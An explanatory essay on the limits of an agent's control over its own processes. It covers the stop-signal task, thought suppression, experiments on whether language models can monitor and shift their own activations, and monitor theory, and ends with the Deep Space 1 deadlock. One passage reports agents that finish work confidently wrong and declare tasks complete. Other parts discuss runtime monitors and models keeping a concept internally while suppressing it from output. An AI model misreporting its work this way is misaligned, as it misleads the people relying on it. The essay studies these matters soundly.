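An agent that describes its own processes accurately may still be unable to change them. Suppose the nursemaid orders a nanny to open a gate and then detects a baby behind it. The nursemaid recognizes its mistake, but if the gate is already swinging, the nursemaid can't take the order back. Psychologists study a simple version of this problem with the stop-signal task, in which people begin an action and then have to cancel it.

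### A race between acting and stopping

In a typical version of the task, an arrow appears on a screen and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible. On about a quarter of trials, a stop signal (a tone or a cross) follows the arrow after a short delay, and the participant has to withhold the response. In 1984 the psychologists Gordon Logan and William Cowan explained performance in such tasks as a race between two concurrent processes. The arrow starts one that leads to the key press, and the stop signal starts one that can prevent it. The person withholds the response only if the stopping process finishes first.

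A successful stop leaves nothing to time, so researchers have to work out the stopping time from how often people fail. Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan (2018), in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm*, give the rule for the simplest case, in which stopping always takes the same time:

P(failure) = P(response time < signal delay + stopping time)

Suppose a person's response times follow a normal distribution with an average of 500 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100, and stopping takes 220 milliseconds. If a stop signal comes 180 milliseconds after the arrow, it takes effect at 400 milliseconds, which is one standard deviation below the average. About 16 per cent of responses are faster than that, so the person fails to stop them.

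| Delay before the stop signal | Stopping finishes at | Failures to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 180 ms | 400 ms | 16% |
| 280 ms | 500 ms | 50% |
| 380 ms | 600 ms | 84% |

These times are close to measured ones. Hannah, Muralidharan and Aron (2022), in *Failing to attend versus failing to stop*, treat a stopping time of about 250 ± 40 milliseconds as typical. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* reports an average response time of 543 milliseconds among 8,464 participants in a study of adolescent development.

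The 50 per cent failure rate is also typical, but only because experimenters arrange it. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends lengthening the delay after each success and shortening it after each failure. People then fail about half the time however good they are at stopping, but they differ in how long a delay they can cope with.

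The race model predicts that the responses people fail to stop will be faster than their ordinary ones, because only fast responses finish before the stopping process can block them. In the worked example with a delay of 280 milliseconds, the responses that people fail to stop average about 420 milliseconds instead of 500. The adolescents' responses on failed stops averaged 456 milliseconds, 87 milliseconds faster than their ordinary responses. But 6.2 per cent of the adolescents were slower on failed stops, which suggests that the stop signal also interfered with their responding.

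Such interference matters more when stopping takes some thought. *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* found that acting and stopping strongly affected each other when people had to stop for one signal and ignore another. The simple race model therefore works best when stopping is almost a prepared reflex. A nursemaid that has to judge whether a search is worth abandoning has a harder task, so it would probably take longer to stop, and the judgement might also slow the search. It would also have to detect the problem on its own, without an experimenter to supply the stop signal.

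### Waiting, preparing and failing to notice

People can stop more often if they act more slowly. In the worked example, raising the average response time from 500 to 600 milliseconds cuts failures at the middle delay from 50 to 16 per cent, but it also slows the three-quarters of responses that never need stopping. Lappin and Eriksen found in 1966 that participants slowed down to keep their failure rate constant. Verbruggen and colleagues advise experimenters to tell people not to wait for the signal.

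People may also be able to speed up stopping itself. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* reports that people stop faster when stop signals are frequent. An earlier study found the same difference, but it disappeared after the researchers excluded participants whose results violated the race model's assumptions. The newer study checked for such violations in four ways and found none.

Some failures happen because the stopping process never starts. Researchers call these trigger failures and usually attribute them to lapses of attention. If trigger failures happen on 10 per cent of trials, the failure rate at the shortest delay in the worked example rises from 16 to 24 per cent, and stopping will fail one time in ten even when the signal appears together with the arrow. *Reliability of triggering the stop process* found trigger failures in every participant, at rates from 2.5 to 45 per cent.

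To observe such failures directly, Hannah and colleagues had people move a mouse cursor to a target instead of pressing a key. The movement took about 400 milliseconds, and people could interrupt it almost until the cursor arrived. If someone had ample time to stop but still reached the target, the researchers inferred that the stopping process had never started. This happened on only about 1 per cent of trials.

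Confusing a trigger failure with a slow stop can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Researchers had long attributed the trouble people with schizophrenia have in stopping an action to weak inhibition. *Failures of cognitive control or attention?* reanalysed two data sets and found that patients more often failed to react to the stop signal at all, and were slower to begin stopping when they did react. The paper attributes both problems to attention. Of the four conditions for total control, these patients seem to have had more trouble with monitoring than with authority.

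The mouse experiment is also relevant to whether an action has a point of no return. *The Point of No Return* (Logan, 2015) calls this point a fundamental limit on the control of thought and action. For simple movements, it comes very late. Matzke and colleagues review evidence that the unstoppable part of a response is very brief and comes just before the end. People who notice the signal to stop in time can therefore nearly always stop their hands.

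### Trying not to think of a white bear

Logan and Cowan meant their theory to cover thoughts as well as actions, and proposed that a person's own error could start the stopping process. But stopping an action doesn't necessarily stop the thought behind it. *Imagining is Not Doing but Involves Specific Motor Commands* describes experiments in which Logan had people press keys to show whether a word belonged to a category or rhymed with another word. On some trials, they got a signal to withhold the key press. Later memory tests for the words indicated that they had finished the judgement even when they had stopped the key press.

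Stopping a thought on purpose is harder still. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked students to say whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they did. On average, the students thought of the bear more than once a minute. When the researchers then asked them to think of it, they did so more often than students who had been free to think of it from the start. This increase is called the rebound effect, and it was weaker among students told to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind.

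Wegner later explained these results by proposing that suppression involves two processes. One is the person's effort to find something else to think about. The other is an automatic search for the unwanted thought, which lets the person act if it appears. Searching for a white bear requires representing one, which makes the thought more likely to come to mind. The effortful process normally compensates, but it weakens when the person is tired or busy, while the automatic search continues. If this is right, suppression fails partly because of the monitoring it requires.

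Later studies support some of this theory. In 2001 Abramowitz, Tolin and Street combined the results of 28 controlled studies and found a rebound effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. An effect of that size means that the average person who has suppressed a thought will later have it more often than about 62 per cent of people who haven't. Abramowitz and colleagues found no general increase in how often people had the thought while they were still suppressing it. In 2020 Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis analysed 31 studies and found an increase during suppression only when people were also doing another demanding task. They found the rebound effect with or without such a task.

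The psychologist Michael Anderson and his group have evidence that people can learn to suppress thoughts without this result. Mamat and Anderson (2023, *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*) trained 120 adults in 16 countries online for three days. Each participant listed events they feared, events they hoped for and neutral events, and chose a reminder word for each. In training, they looked at a reminder and tried to keep the event out of mind without distracting themselves with other thoughts. Sixty-one practised on their fears and the rest on neutral events.

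Those who practised suppressing their fears later found them less vivid and less upsetting. Only 6 of the 61 reported that the suppressed fears had become more vivid, about the same rate as for unsuppressed events. Among participants with probable post-traumatic stress disorder, scores for negative symptoms fell by 16 per cent in the group that suppressed fears and by 5 per cent in the group that suppressed neutral events. Participants rated their own symptoms, so their expectations may have contributed to the improvement.

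The two kinds of experiment probably test different abilities. Wegner's students had to watch for thoughts of the bear for five minutes, with no cue for when one would come. In Anderson's task, the reminder word shows when the thought is likely to come, so the person doesn't need to keep searching for it. Everyday worries can start either way. A mourner can prepare for the sight of an empty chair, but not for a thought that comes without any obvious reminder.

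Researchers also disagree about whether people suppress thoughts by stopping them, as they stop actions. *Dynamic targeting enables domain-general inhibitory control over action and thought*, from Anderson's group, reports that stopping an action and suppressing a thought use the same two regions in the right prefrontal cortex. They act on the motor cortex to stop a movement, and on the hippocampus, which is important for memory, to stop a thought. A classifier trained to detect action-stopping from activity in these regions could also detect thought suppression. *Whither Inhibition?* argues instead that people may control attention mainly by concentrating on what they want to do, and that only stopping movements may need inhibition. The red Volkswagen fits this argument because it helped by giving the students something else to think about.

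### Can a language model shift its own activations?

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can deliberately change their internal states. It adapts neurofeedback, a method in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. The researchers chose a direction in the space of a model's possible activations, such as the one that best separates moral from immoral behaviour. They then showed the model many sentences, each labelled 0 or 1 according to where the model's activations for that sentence fell along this direction.

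In the reporting task, the model had to predict the label for a new sentence. It improved with more examples, and did best when the direction had a clear meaning. It did worse on directions that accounted for little of the variation in its activations. Even at its best, it fell well short of an ideal observer with full access to the activations.

In the control tasks, the researchers asked the model to imitate one of the labels. When the model wrote its own sentence, its activations moved in the requested direction, and Llama-3.1-70B could sometimes push them beyond their usual range. When the researchers supplied a sentence chosen at random, the model could still shift its activations, but much less, and the shift was close to zero in early layers. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report and control only a small part of their internal activity.

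The models' architecture helps explain why writing freely makes such a difference. Each token's activations pass through the layers in one direction, so a late layer can influence earlier ones only through the words the model writes and then reads as new input. If researchers fix those words, something the model detects two-thirds of the way through the network cannot affect the layers before it.

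Writing freely also gives the model an easier way to succeed. If all the sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts, the model can write about another kind act, and its activations will shift accordingly. Lindsey points out that even when researchers overwrite the model's sentence, the shift may come from the model preparing to write something similar. The model would then be changing its activations as people change their thoughts by planning a sentence, without observing the activations.

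Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, tried to exclude this explanation by not telling the model what its score measured. They told it only to repeat one fixed sentence and to maximise the score, which ranged from 0 to 100. For one group of sentences, for example, the score measured how positive the model's activations were. After 50 rounds, they compared sessions that rewarded positive activations with sessions that rewarded negative ones.

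Across four models, three sets of sentences and several layers, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction. These differences were all small, at less than half a standard deviation, and 19 of the 45 came from a single model. In the sentiment tests, activations also became more positive over the rounds when the scores were random, so a rising score alone wasn't evidence of control.

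A model could fail this test because it can't shift its activations, or because it can shift them but never discovers which shift earns a higher score. People succeed at similar tasks, but their training often lasts hours or days, during which their brains can change physically. The models had only the conversation to learn from. Aoki and colleagues accept that failing the test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

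In his own experiment, Lindsey told the models what to think about, so they did not have to discover it. He asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. He then compared their activations with the pattern for that word, which he had obtained in the same way as for concept injection. Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. Putting the word in a positive or negative statement, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", had much less effect or none.

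In most of the models, the word remained more active than unrelated words even after an instruction not to think about it. Simply reading the word could produce this result without a white bear effect, since an instruction not to think about aquariums contains the word "aquariums". *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) made a fairer comparison, with text that mentions the word but gives no instruction. It found that a concept was usually harder to detect after an instruction to suppress it than after a plain mention. The concept was still much easier to detect than one the text hadn't mentioned, so the instruction had some effect but left much of the concept in place.

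Adding another task may weaken suppression in models, as it does in people. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that models told not to produce a concept showed a rebound under load. Some attention heads first suppressed the concept, then others in the middle layers partly restored it.

In the newer models Lindsey tested, including Opus 4.1, the concept faded by the final layer, so the model could represent aquariums without being more likely to write about them. In older models, the concept stayed active through the final layer. This suggests that newer models are better at keeping a thought out of their output, which doesn't mean they are better at getting rid of it.

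### Agents that know their weaknesses and carry on

An agent with little power over its activations could still govern itself by acting on what it knows, for instance by asking for help with a task it is bad at. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether language models do this. It first measured 16 models' performance in eight subject areas and counted an area as weak for a model if the model scored below its own median there. The models then received tasks with two parts that called for different skills. A confident failure was a part in a weak area that the model did by itself and got wrong. Declining the part or passing it to a tool didn't count.

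Suppose an agent has to translate a supplier's letter and calculate the interest on an overdue bill. Its record shows that it often gets arithmetic wrong, and it has a calculator. It translates the letter well but works out the interest without the calculator and gets the wrong figure. It then reports that the task is complete. The supplier receives the wrong amount, although the agent had everything it needed to avoid the mistake.

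Without help, the models failed confidently on 60 per cent of the parts in their weak areas. Showing them their own scores made no significant difference. Confident failures fell substantially, to 14 per cent, only when a separate program enforced the decision about which parts a model could do alone. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026), which relies on Wang's results, calls this problem "monitoring-without-control".

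The large drop is partly a result of the scoring. A program that stops a model from working alone in its weak areas will reduce confident failures there almost by definition, but it may also prevent right answers. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang gives a smaller reduction, from about 562 silent failures per 1,000 tasks to 214. The models he tested, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the strongest ones. The more informative result is that giving the models their scores didn't help, which suggests that imperfect knowledge of their own abilities wasn't the only cause of their failures.

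Researchers can often change what a model does by altering its internal states from outside. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model represented two competing answers, such as Paris and New York for the capital of France. Strengthening the internal representation of one answer switched the model to it in 67 to 85 per cent of cases. The models could also often report which answer was dominant, so they had some ability to monitor these states, but the experiment didn't test whether they could use that monitoring to change them.

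### Too late or without effect

Giving an agent more time is a good way to find out why its control failed. If its instruction came too late, an earlier signal should solve the problem, but extra time won't help if the process doesn't respond to the instruction.

Most failures in the stop-signal task are failures of timing. In the worked example, a person would fail to stop only about 2 per cent of the time if the signal came after 80 milliseconds. This favours Sloman's view, because when stopping fails, the key press is already under way while the person is still reacting to the signal. The economic view explains why people don't wait until they are sure. Waiting delays every response, so they slow down only as far as stopping is worth it to them, much as the expected value of control would predict.

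Wegner asked students not to think of a white bear for five minutes, but the thought kept returning. This is a failure of authority, and it also fits Sloman's view, since the disturbance comes from a search with a useful purpose. In this respect it resembles perturbance, such as that caused by bereavement, though a white bear matters far less to people. The benefits of suppression training give some support to Fletcher and Carruthers, although a separate reflective layer could also improve with practice. The economic view has more difficulty explaining these benefits, because people with distressing fears presumably had good reason to suppress those fears before training. Its defenders could reply that practice made suppression easier and therefore more worthwhile.

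The neurofeedback results are mixed. Models can't send information from a later layer back to earlier ones, which is a timing problem, but 50 rounds of feedback gave them little additional control. They did best when they could write their own sentences. This last finding is closest to Fletcher and Carruthers's view, since Jane also used words to steer her thinking in the card puzzle.

Wang's agents had their scores before they started work, so lack of time doesn't explain their failures. The success of the separate program gives some support to Kennedy's case for putting control in more than one place, although nothing monitored that program. The economic view also offers an explanation. If training rewards right answers and treats a wrong answer no worse than a refusal, a model does best by always answering, however unsure it is. Researchers could test this by training models with different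 penalties for wrong answers. If heavier penalties made the models use their scores, the models were already able to control themselves, but their training hadn't rewarded it.

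## Whether a better design could achieve total control

Better training might lead an agent to use the control it already has. Experiments on existing people and models can't show whether some other design could have total control, because any failure might be due to the design tested. Mathematical arguments can answer the question, but only for designs that meet their assumptions. A designer could build an agent that doesn't meet them, so each assumption needs as much attention as the conclusion.

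### Too few responses

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, published the law of requisite variety, which concerns the number of different responses a controller needs. Suppose eight things can go wrong with the nursemaid's planner, and its reflective layer can intervene in four ways. This invented table gives the result of each combination, labelled a to h:

| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
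|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | h | g | f |
| 2 | b | a | h | g |
| 3 | c | b | a | h |
| 4 | d | c | b | a |
| 5 | e | d | c | b |
| 6 | f | e | d | c |
| 7 | g | f | e | d |
| 8 | h | g | f | e |

The law assumes that no result appears twice in the same column, so different disturbances need different responses to end in the same result. With four columns, each result can cover at most four of the eight disturbances. The layer will therefore produce at least two different results across the eight. In this table it can keep to two by getting *a* for the first four disturbances and *e* for the rest. If only *a* is acceptable, the layer will fail on half of the disturbances.

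*Ashby Ch 11*, a commentary on Ashby's book, gives the general rule. With r disturbances and c responses, there are at least r/c outcomes, or in logarithms:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Measured in bits, the nursemaid's example gives 3 − 2 = 1, and one bit distinguishes two outcomes.

The law limits the number of different outcomes, regardless of how good they are. If a and e are both acceptable, four responses are enough. The assumption about columns also fails whenever one response, such as restarting the planner, fixes many different faults. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds that variety can fall without any matching response. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet this is normally enough for it to find food and escape poisons. In the nursery, a fence around the ditches would remove a whole class of disturbances without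 the nursemaid having to respond.

A layer can also combine responses. Ten independent on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, so a small mechanism can produce many responses. The law sets a minimum number of responses, but it doesn't rule out total control. The layer still needs a way to select the right response.

### Does a controller need a model?

A tempting argument against total control is that no layer could know enough. If a controller must contain a model of whatever it controls, a layer that controlled the whole agent would have to contain a model of the whole agent, including the layer itself and that model. The premise that a controller must contain such a model is usually based on the good regulator theorem, proved in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970).

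They assume that each state s of the system has a fixed probability, and that the regulator chooses its response r according to s. Together, s and r determine an outcome z. The best regulator is the one that makes the outcomes most predictable, which means minimising their entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Suppose the layer sometimes stops the planner when it is stuck and sometimes restarts it, with different results. The layer could make the outcomes more predictable by favoring the response whose result is more common overall, so its original policy wasn't the best. In the best policy, all the responses the layer uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can then keep one of them and drop the others without changing the outcome, which leaves a single response for each state. Conant and Ashby call this rule from states to responses a model.

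Conant and Ashby's Good Regulator Theorem requires only a very weak kind of model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that just copying its input to its output would qualify a regulator as a model. He also points out that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, which a reflective layer may not. A rule that stops every search after five minutes assigns one response to each reading of a clock, so it could count as a model of the planner although it contains nothing about planning. Conant and Ashby allow that some regulators that aren't models do just as well, though they call these "unnecessarily complex".

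Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. It has to make the best possible decisions, receive its information in stages, and keep as little of that information as it can. It also has to be one that could face many different decisions, depending on the later information. Such a regulator must store the equivalent of a probability for each state of the system, given what it has observed. Reflective layers probably receive information in stages, but few real agents make the best possible decisions.

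In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can keep things within some set of good states, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. This holds even when the agent is regulating its own internal state. But the beliefs may be trivial, they concern the environment, and a different observer might attribute different ones. None of these theorems requires a self-controlling agent to contain a complete copy of itself, so the argument that starts from that requirement fails.

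Conant and Ashby also argue, more importantly for self-control, that a regulator which responds only to errors can never remove all variation, whereas one that responds to the causes of errors could in principle be perfect. A cow, for example, generates heat when its blood cools, but sensors in its skin detect cold air and start the response earlier. A nursemaid that abandons the infirmary problem after four failed searches is responding to errors. To act on causes, its layer would have to track what all the other processes were doing as they did it.

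### A snapshot of a moment that never happened

Recording the state of many separately running processes at the same instant is hard. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, considered processes that share neither a clock nor a memory and communicate only by messages. Suppose two nannies pass the only key to the charger back and forth. If an observer records the first nanny while she has the key, then records the corridor between the two after she has sent the key, the combined record shows two keys. Recording the corridor first can produce a record with no key.

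Their algorithm prevents such errors, provided that messages arrive in order and none get lost:

1. One process records its own state, then sends a special message called a marker along each of its outgoing channels before sending anything else.
2. When another process receives a marker for the first time, it records its own state, records that channel as empty, and sends out markers in the same way.
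3. For each of its other incoming channels, a process records the messages that arrive after it has recorded its own state and before that channel's marker.

The resulting snapshot is consistent, but it may not match the system's actual state at any moment. Suppose the nursemaid has a free planner and a calm lookout. The planner records that it is free and sends a marker to the lookout. While the marker is on its way, the planner sends the lookout a routine request and becomes busy. The lookout then sends a warning and becomes alert, and the planner receives the warning and becomes free again. When the marker arrives, the lookout records that it is alert. The snapshot shows a free planner, an alert lookout and a warning on its way between them, but the planner was busy the whole time the warning was on its way.

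Chandy and Lamport proved that the recorded state is one that could have occurred between the start and the end of the recording. This one would have occurred if the lookout had sent its warning before the planner made its request. The algorithm is therefore reliable for stable properties, which stay true once they become true, such as deadlock, where processes wait for each other and none can continue. If the snapshot contains a deadlock, the system is deadlocked when the recording ends. If it doesn't, there was no deadlock when the recording began, but one may have formed since.

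Total control also depends on detecting brief states, such as a planner being about to send a bad order, and a snapshot is poor evidence of those. But this difficulty comes from the lack of a shared clock and memory. A single computer has both, so it can pause all its processes and copy its memory exactly. If the nursemaid did this, it would have an accurate picture of its own mind, but it would not be watching the ditches during the pause.

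### Processes that do the opposite

A layer could act in time without up-to-date information if it could predict what each process would do next. But it can't always predict a process that reads the prediction and then does something else. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes a laboratory version, in which a predictor has to state which of two results an experiment will record. The equipment's controller reads the prediction and chooses a setting that produces the other result.

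In the nursemaid, the layer might have to announce by a deadline whether the planner will switch to a new task. The planner reads the announcement and does the opposite. If we write the prediction as p and the action as a, with 1 for switching and 0 for staying, then:

a = 1 − p

A correct prediction requires a = p, but neither 0 nor 1 satisfies both equations. A more powerful predictor would do no better, because the planner only has to reverse the predictor's finished answer. Turing used this method, called a diagonal argument, to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

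*On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* (Wolpert, 2000) extended the idea to any physical device in a universe that could also contain a copy of it. Even in a deterministic universe, no such device can be guaranteed to predict every feature of that universe correctly. Nor can any device be guaranteed to observe whatever feature someone specifies and report it while the report is still true.

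These proofs need only one case in which the predictor fails, so they don't show that failures are common. They also assume that the process can read the prediction. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that they don't rule out one person predicting another, for example by sealing the prediction in an envelope that the other person opens only after it has come true. A designer could likewise hide the layer's predictions from the planner, but then the planner couldn't use a warning that it was about to get stuck, which is one of the most useful things self-monitoring can provide.

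The argument also limits only how accurately the layer can predict a process, not how much it can control it. If the layer needs the contrary planner to stay on its task, it can announce that the planner will switch. All its predictions will be wrong, but it will have complete control over that choice.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping things

Instead of relying on prediction, the layer might just stop any process that is about to do something forbidden. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and halt the program. Most security mechanisms built into operating systems work this way.

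His example is a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second state when the program reads a file, and from then on it halts the program if the program tries to send a message.

Three facts limit such a monitor. It has to judge each run of the program by itself, because it can't observe what the program would have done in other circumstances. It can't see the future, so it mustn't let a forbidden run continue in the hope that later steps will put things right. And if it rejects a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that the only rules which fit these limits are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Formally, if a run σ breaks a safety property G, there is a step i at which it is already too late:

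σ ∉ G ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, (the first i steps of σ, then τ) ∉ G

"Never open a gate with a baby behind it" is a safety property, but "every baby with a low battery eventually gets charged" is not. However long a baby has waited, the nursemaid could still charge it next, so no finite record can prove that the second rule has been broken, and the monitor never has grounds to act.

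Adding a ten-minute deadline turns this into a safety property, because the rule is broken once a baby has waited longer than that. The monitor still can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after it halts the nursemaid. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource. He notes that a monitor could enforce the rule if the limit were counted in program steps instead of seconds. But a nursemaid that stood still would then keep the rule even while the baby's battery ran out.

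The theorem covers only monitors that observe and halt. Computer scientists later proved that monitors can enforce some additional rules if they can also suppress a program's actions and insert their own. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor that could order a nanny to recharge the baby might well meet the ten-minute deadline. But it would have to track which nanny was free and which route was clear, which would make it a second planner that could make planning mistakes of its own.

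### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA put an AI program called Remote Agent in charge of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched to test new technology. One part of the program made plans. Another, the Executive, carried them out by running many tasks at once and sending commands to the spacecraft. A third monitored the spacecraft, diagnosed failures and suggested repairs to the Executive.

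*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) describes how engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked part of the Executive two years earlier. They used SPIN, a model checker, which explores every possible order of events in a simplified model of a program. Reducing some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model took six weeks and about twelve person-weeks of work. SPIN then explored up to 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds. The work exposed five errors, four of them caused by how concurrent processes interleaved.

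One of these errors was in a monitor that checked whether the conditions each task relied on still held aboard the spacecraft, and slept when there was nothing new to check. Before going to sleep, it tested whether any event had arrived while it was working. If an event arrived after this test but before the monitor was asleep, the monitor went to sleep without handling it. The engineers recommended putting the test and the decision to sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that no other process can interrupt.

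Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of Monday 17 May. According to SpaceDaily, it ran successfully for nearly a day and dealt with a simulated instrument failure. At seven on Tuesday morning, the team on the ground noticed that Remote Agent hadn't shut down the ion engine as expected. The Executive had stopped issuing commands, although other parts of the program were still running. The spacecraft was safe. The team collected diagnostic data and sent a command to end the run that afternoon.

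Two of the Executive's tasks had each been waiting for the other. If we call them A and B, the deadlock happened like this:

1. A checked whether B had sent it a new signal, found none, and decided to wait for one.
2. B sent its signal before A had started to wait.
3. A started waiting, having missed the signal.
4. B waited for a signal from A, which A would send only after waking up.

The code lacked a critical section around A's check and its wait, the same error that SPIN had exposed in a different part of the Executive in 1997. The ground team found it by late Tuesday afternoon and wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had been tested too little and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. On Friday Remote Agent flew the spacecraft for another six hours with the error still in place, and completed the remaining 30 per cent of its objectives.

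That same Friday, the engineers at Ames began testing whether their methods could have found the error. The flight team gave them the code without telling them where to look. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines, partly because they resembled the 1997 error. A second group received these lines on Saturday afternoon, without knowing what the first group suspected, and built a model of them. It spent most of its time working out what the code did. On Sunday morning, a new tool called Java PathFinder found the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

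The 1997 check had missed the bug because programmers wrote the faulty code afterwards, and because the check was a trial of the method, not meant to cover the whole Executive. Nicola Muscettola of the experiment team told the journalist John McHale that the team had also run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. Those runs could not rule out a rare bug, because two processes that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and 3,000 successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of about one in a thousand, even if conditions on the ground perfectly match those in flight.

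Concurrency caused a deadlock that nobody intended, and the Executive couldn't recover on its own because the deadlock had stopped the part that issued commands. Both facts fit Sloman's view, but a few extra lines of code would have prevented the deadlock. It is therefore better evidence that testing can't establish control over concurrent processes than that such control is impossible.

### Guaranteeing one thing

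A designer who doesn't try to control everything the nursemaid thinks can still guarantee some of what it does. Suppose the only requirement is that no gate starts to open while a baby is near it. A small monitor sits between the nursemaid and each gate. It has two states, "clear" and "occupied", and responds to three events: a baby comes near, the last baby leaves, or the nursemaid orders the gate to open. It passes on an order to open only when it is in the "clear" state. There are six combinations of state and event, so a designer can check them all by hand.

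The gate is guaranteed to stay shut whatever the planner does, even if the nursemaid is preoccupied with another problem or an intruder has rewritten its plans. The mechanism is also simple enough that the designer can prove it correct before switching it on, which avoids the regress of monitors. For this one property, the monitor has coverage, accuracy, timing and authority.

It has them only if certain conditions hold, most of which Schneider lists. Every way of opening the gate, including a nursemaid pushing it by hand, must go through the monitor. He warns that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some deeply hidden, and that a rule against sending must cover them all. The nursemaid must be unable to alter the monitor's memory, and the monitor must be able to stop the gate.

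In the nursery, a critical section can keep other processes from acting between the monitor's check and its order, but a baby can still crawl up to the gate in that time. The designer therefore has to allow a margin. If babies crawl at no more than half a metre per second and the gate takes two seconds to open, the monitor should treat any baby within a metre as near. The proof then depends on how fast babies crawl as well as on the code.

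Designers can also combine monitors, and Schneider shows that the combination enforces all their separate rules at once. Designers can therefore build many guarantees from simple parts, but each new monitor can only forbid more actions. In the extreme case, the nursemaid satisfies every rule by doing nothing. If a baby is hurt behind a closed gate, the nursemaid may need to come through it, but the gate monitor will keep it closed as long as the baby is lying there.

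Sometimes an agent needs no monitor while it runs. With proof-carrying code, a program comes with a proof that it obeys a rule, and a computer checks the proof before running the program. This avoids delays and unexpected halts. But a nursemaid agent that edits its own strategies would need a new proof for every edit, so it would have to give up any improvement it couldn't prove safe.

### Giving up concurrency and surprise

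The critical section missing from Remote Agent would have removed concurrency for an instant. A designer could remove concurrency throughout the agent by running the nursemaid's processes one at a time, in a fixed order, and letting each finish its turn without interruption. The reflective layer could then inspect the whole agent between turns and approve each step before it happened. It would not need snapshots, and no signal could arrive between a test and a wait.

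Reviewing every turn slows the agent's reactions. Suppose the agent runs twenty processes in a fixed order and each turn takes 50 milliseconds, so the process watching the ditches runs once a second. If the meta-management layer spends another 50 milliseconds reviewing each turn, the ditch process runs only once every two seconds. Without the reviews, the agent would see a baby that takes a second and a half to reach the ditch in time. With them, the baby may fall in before the ditch process runs again. A faster processor would shorten the cycle, and the delay might not matter in a quiet nursery. The fixed order also lets the designer know the longest possible delay in advance.

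Closing the environment removes other obstacles. If only eight kinds of event can happen in the nursery, the designer can provide eight responses and test each one. Fences can keep the babies away from the ditches, and a ban on new toys can prevent unfamiliar noises. The argument about the attention filter is then much weaker, because someone has already judged how urgent each kind of event is. The nursemaid will be safe in that nursery, but nobody should expect it to cope with a ninth kind of event or work anywhere else.

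Even a closed nursery can have too many states to check. Eighteen true-or-false facts give 262,144 possible states, slightly more than SPIN explored in its largest models of the Executive, and forty give more than a trillion. Engineers leave details out of the model to reduce the number of states, but Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that their own simplifications may have left out errors as well.

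Total control is possible in principle for a small agent that does one thing at a time in a closed environment. Sloman's claim is about agents with many changing motives in a world they can only partly predict, so this doesn't refute it. The formal results don't prove his claim either, because each depends on conditions that a designer can sometimes remove. But removing all of them at once would produce an agent that no longer has the job Sloman described.

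### One property or the whole agent

An agent can have total control of one property and still have very little control of itself overall. A nursemaid with a perfect gate monitor would never open a gate on a baby. But it could still spend all afternoon on the problem of the full infirmary, return to it whenever it tried to stop, and neglect every battery in the nursery, and the gate monitor would not detect any of this.

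A monitor can enforce a rule that no search may run for more than a fixed number of steps. A rule against attempting the same hopeless problem four times is harder to enforce, because the monitor must test whether two attempts concern the same problem and whether that problem is hopeless. If either test is wrong, the monitor will reliably enforce the wrong rule. To guarantee that the nursemaid never wastes an afternoon, a designer would have to define waste precisely enough for a monitor to detect it in a finite number of steps, even in problems nobody has seen before.
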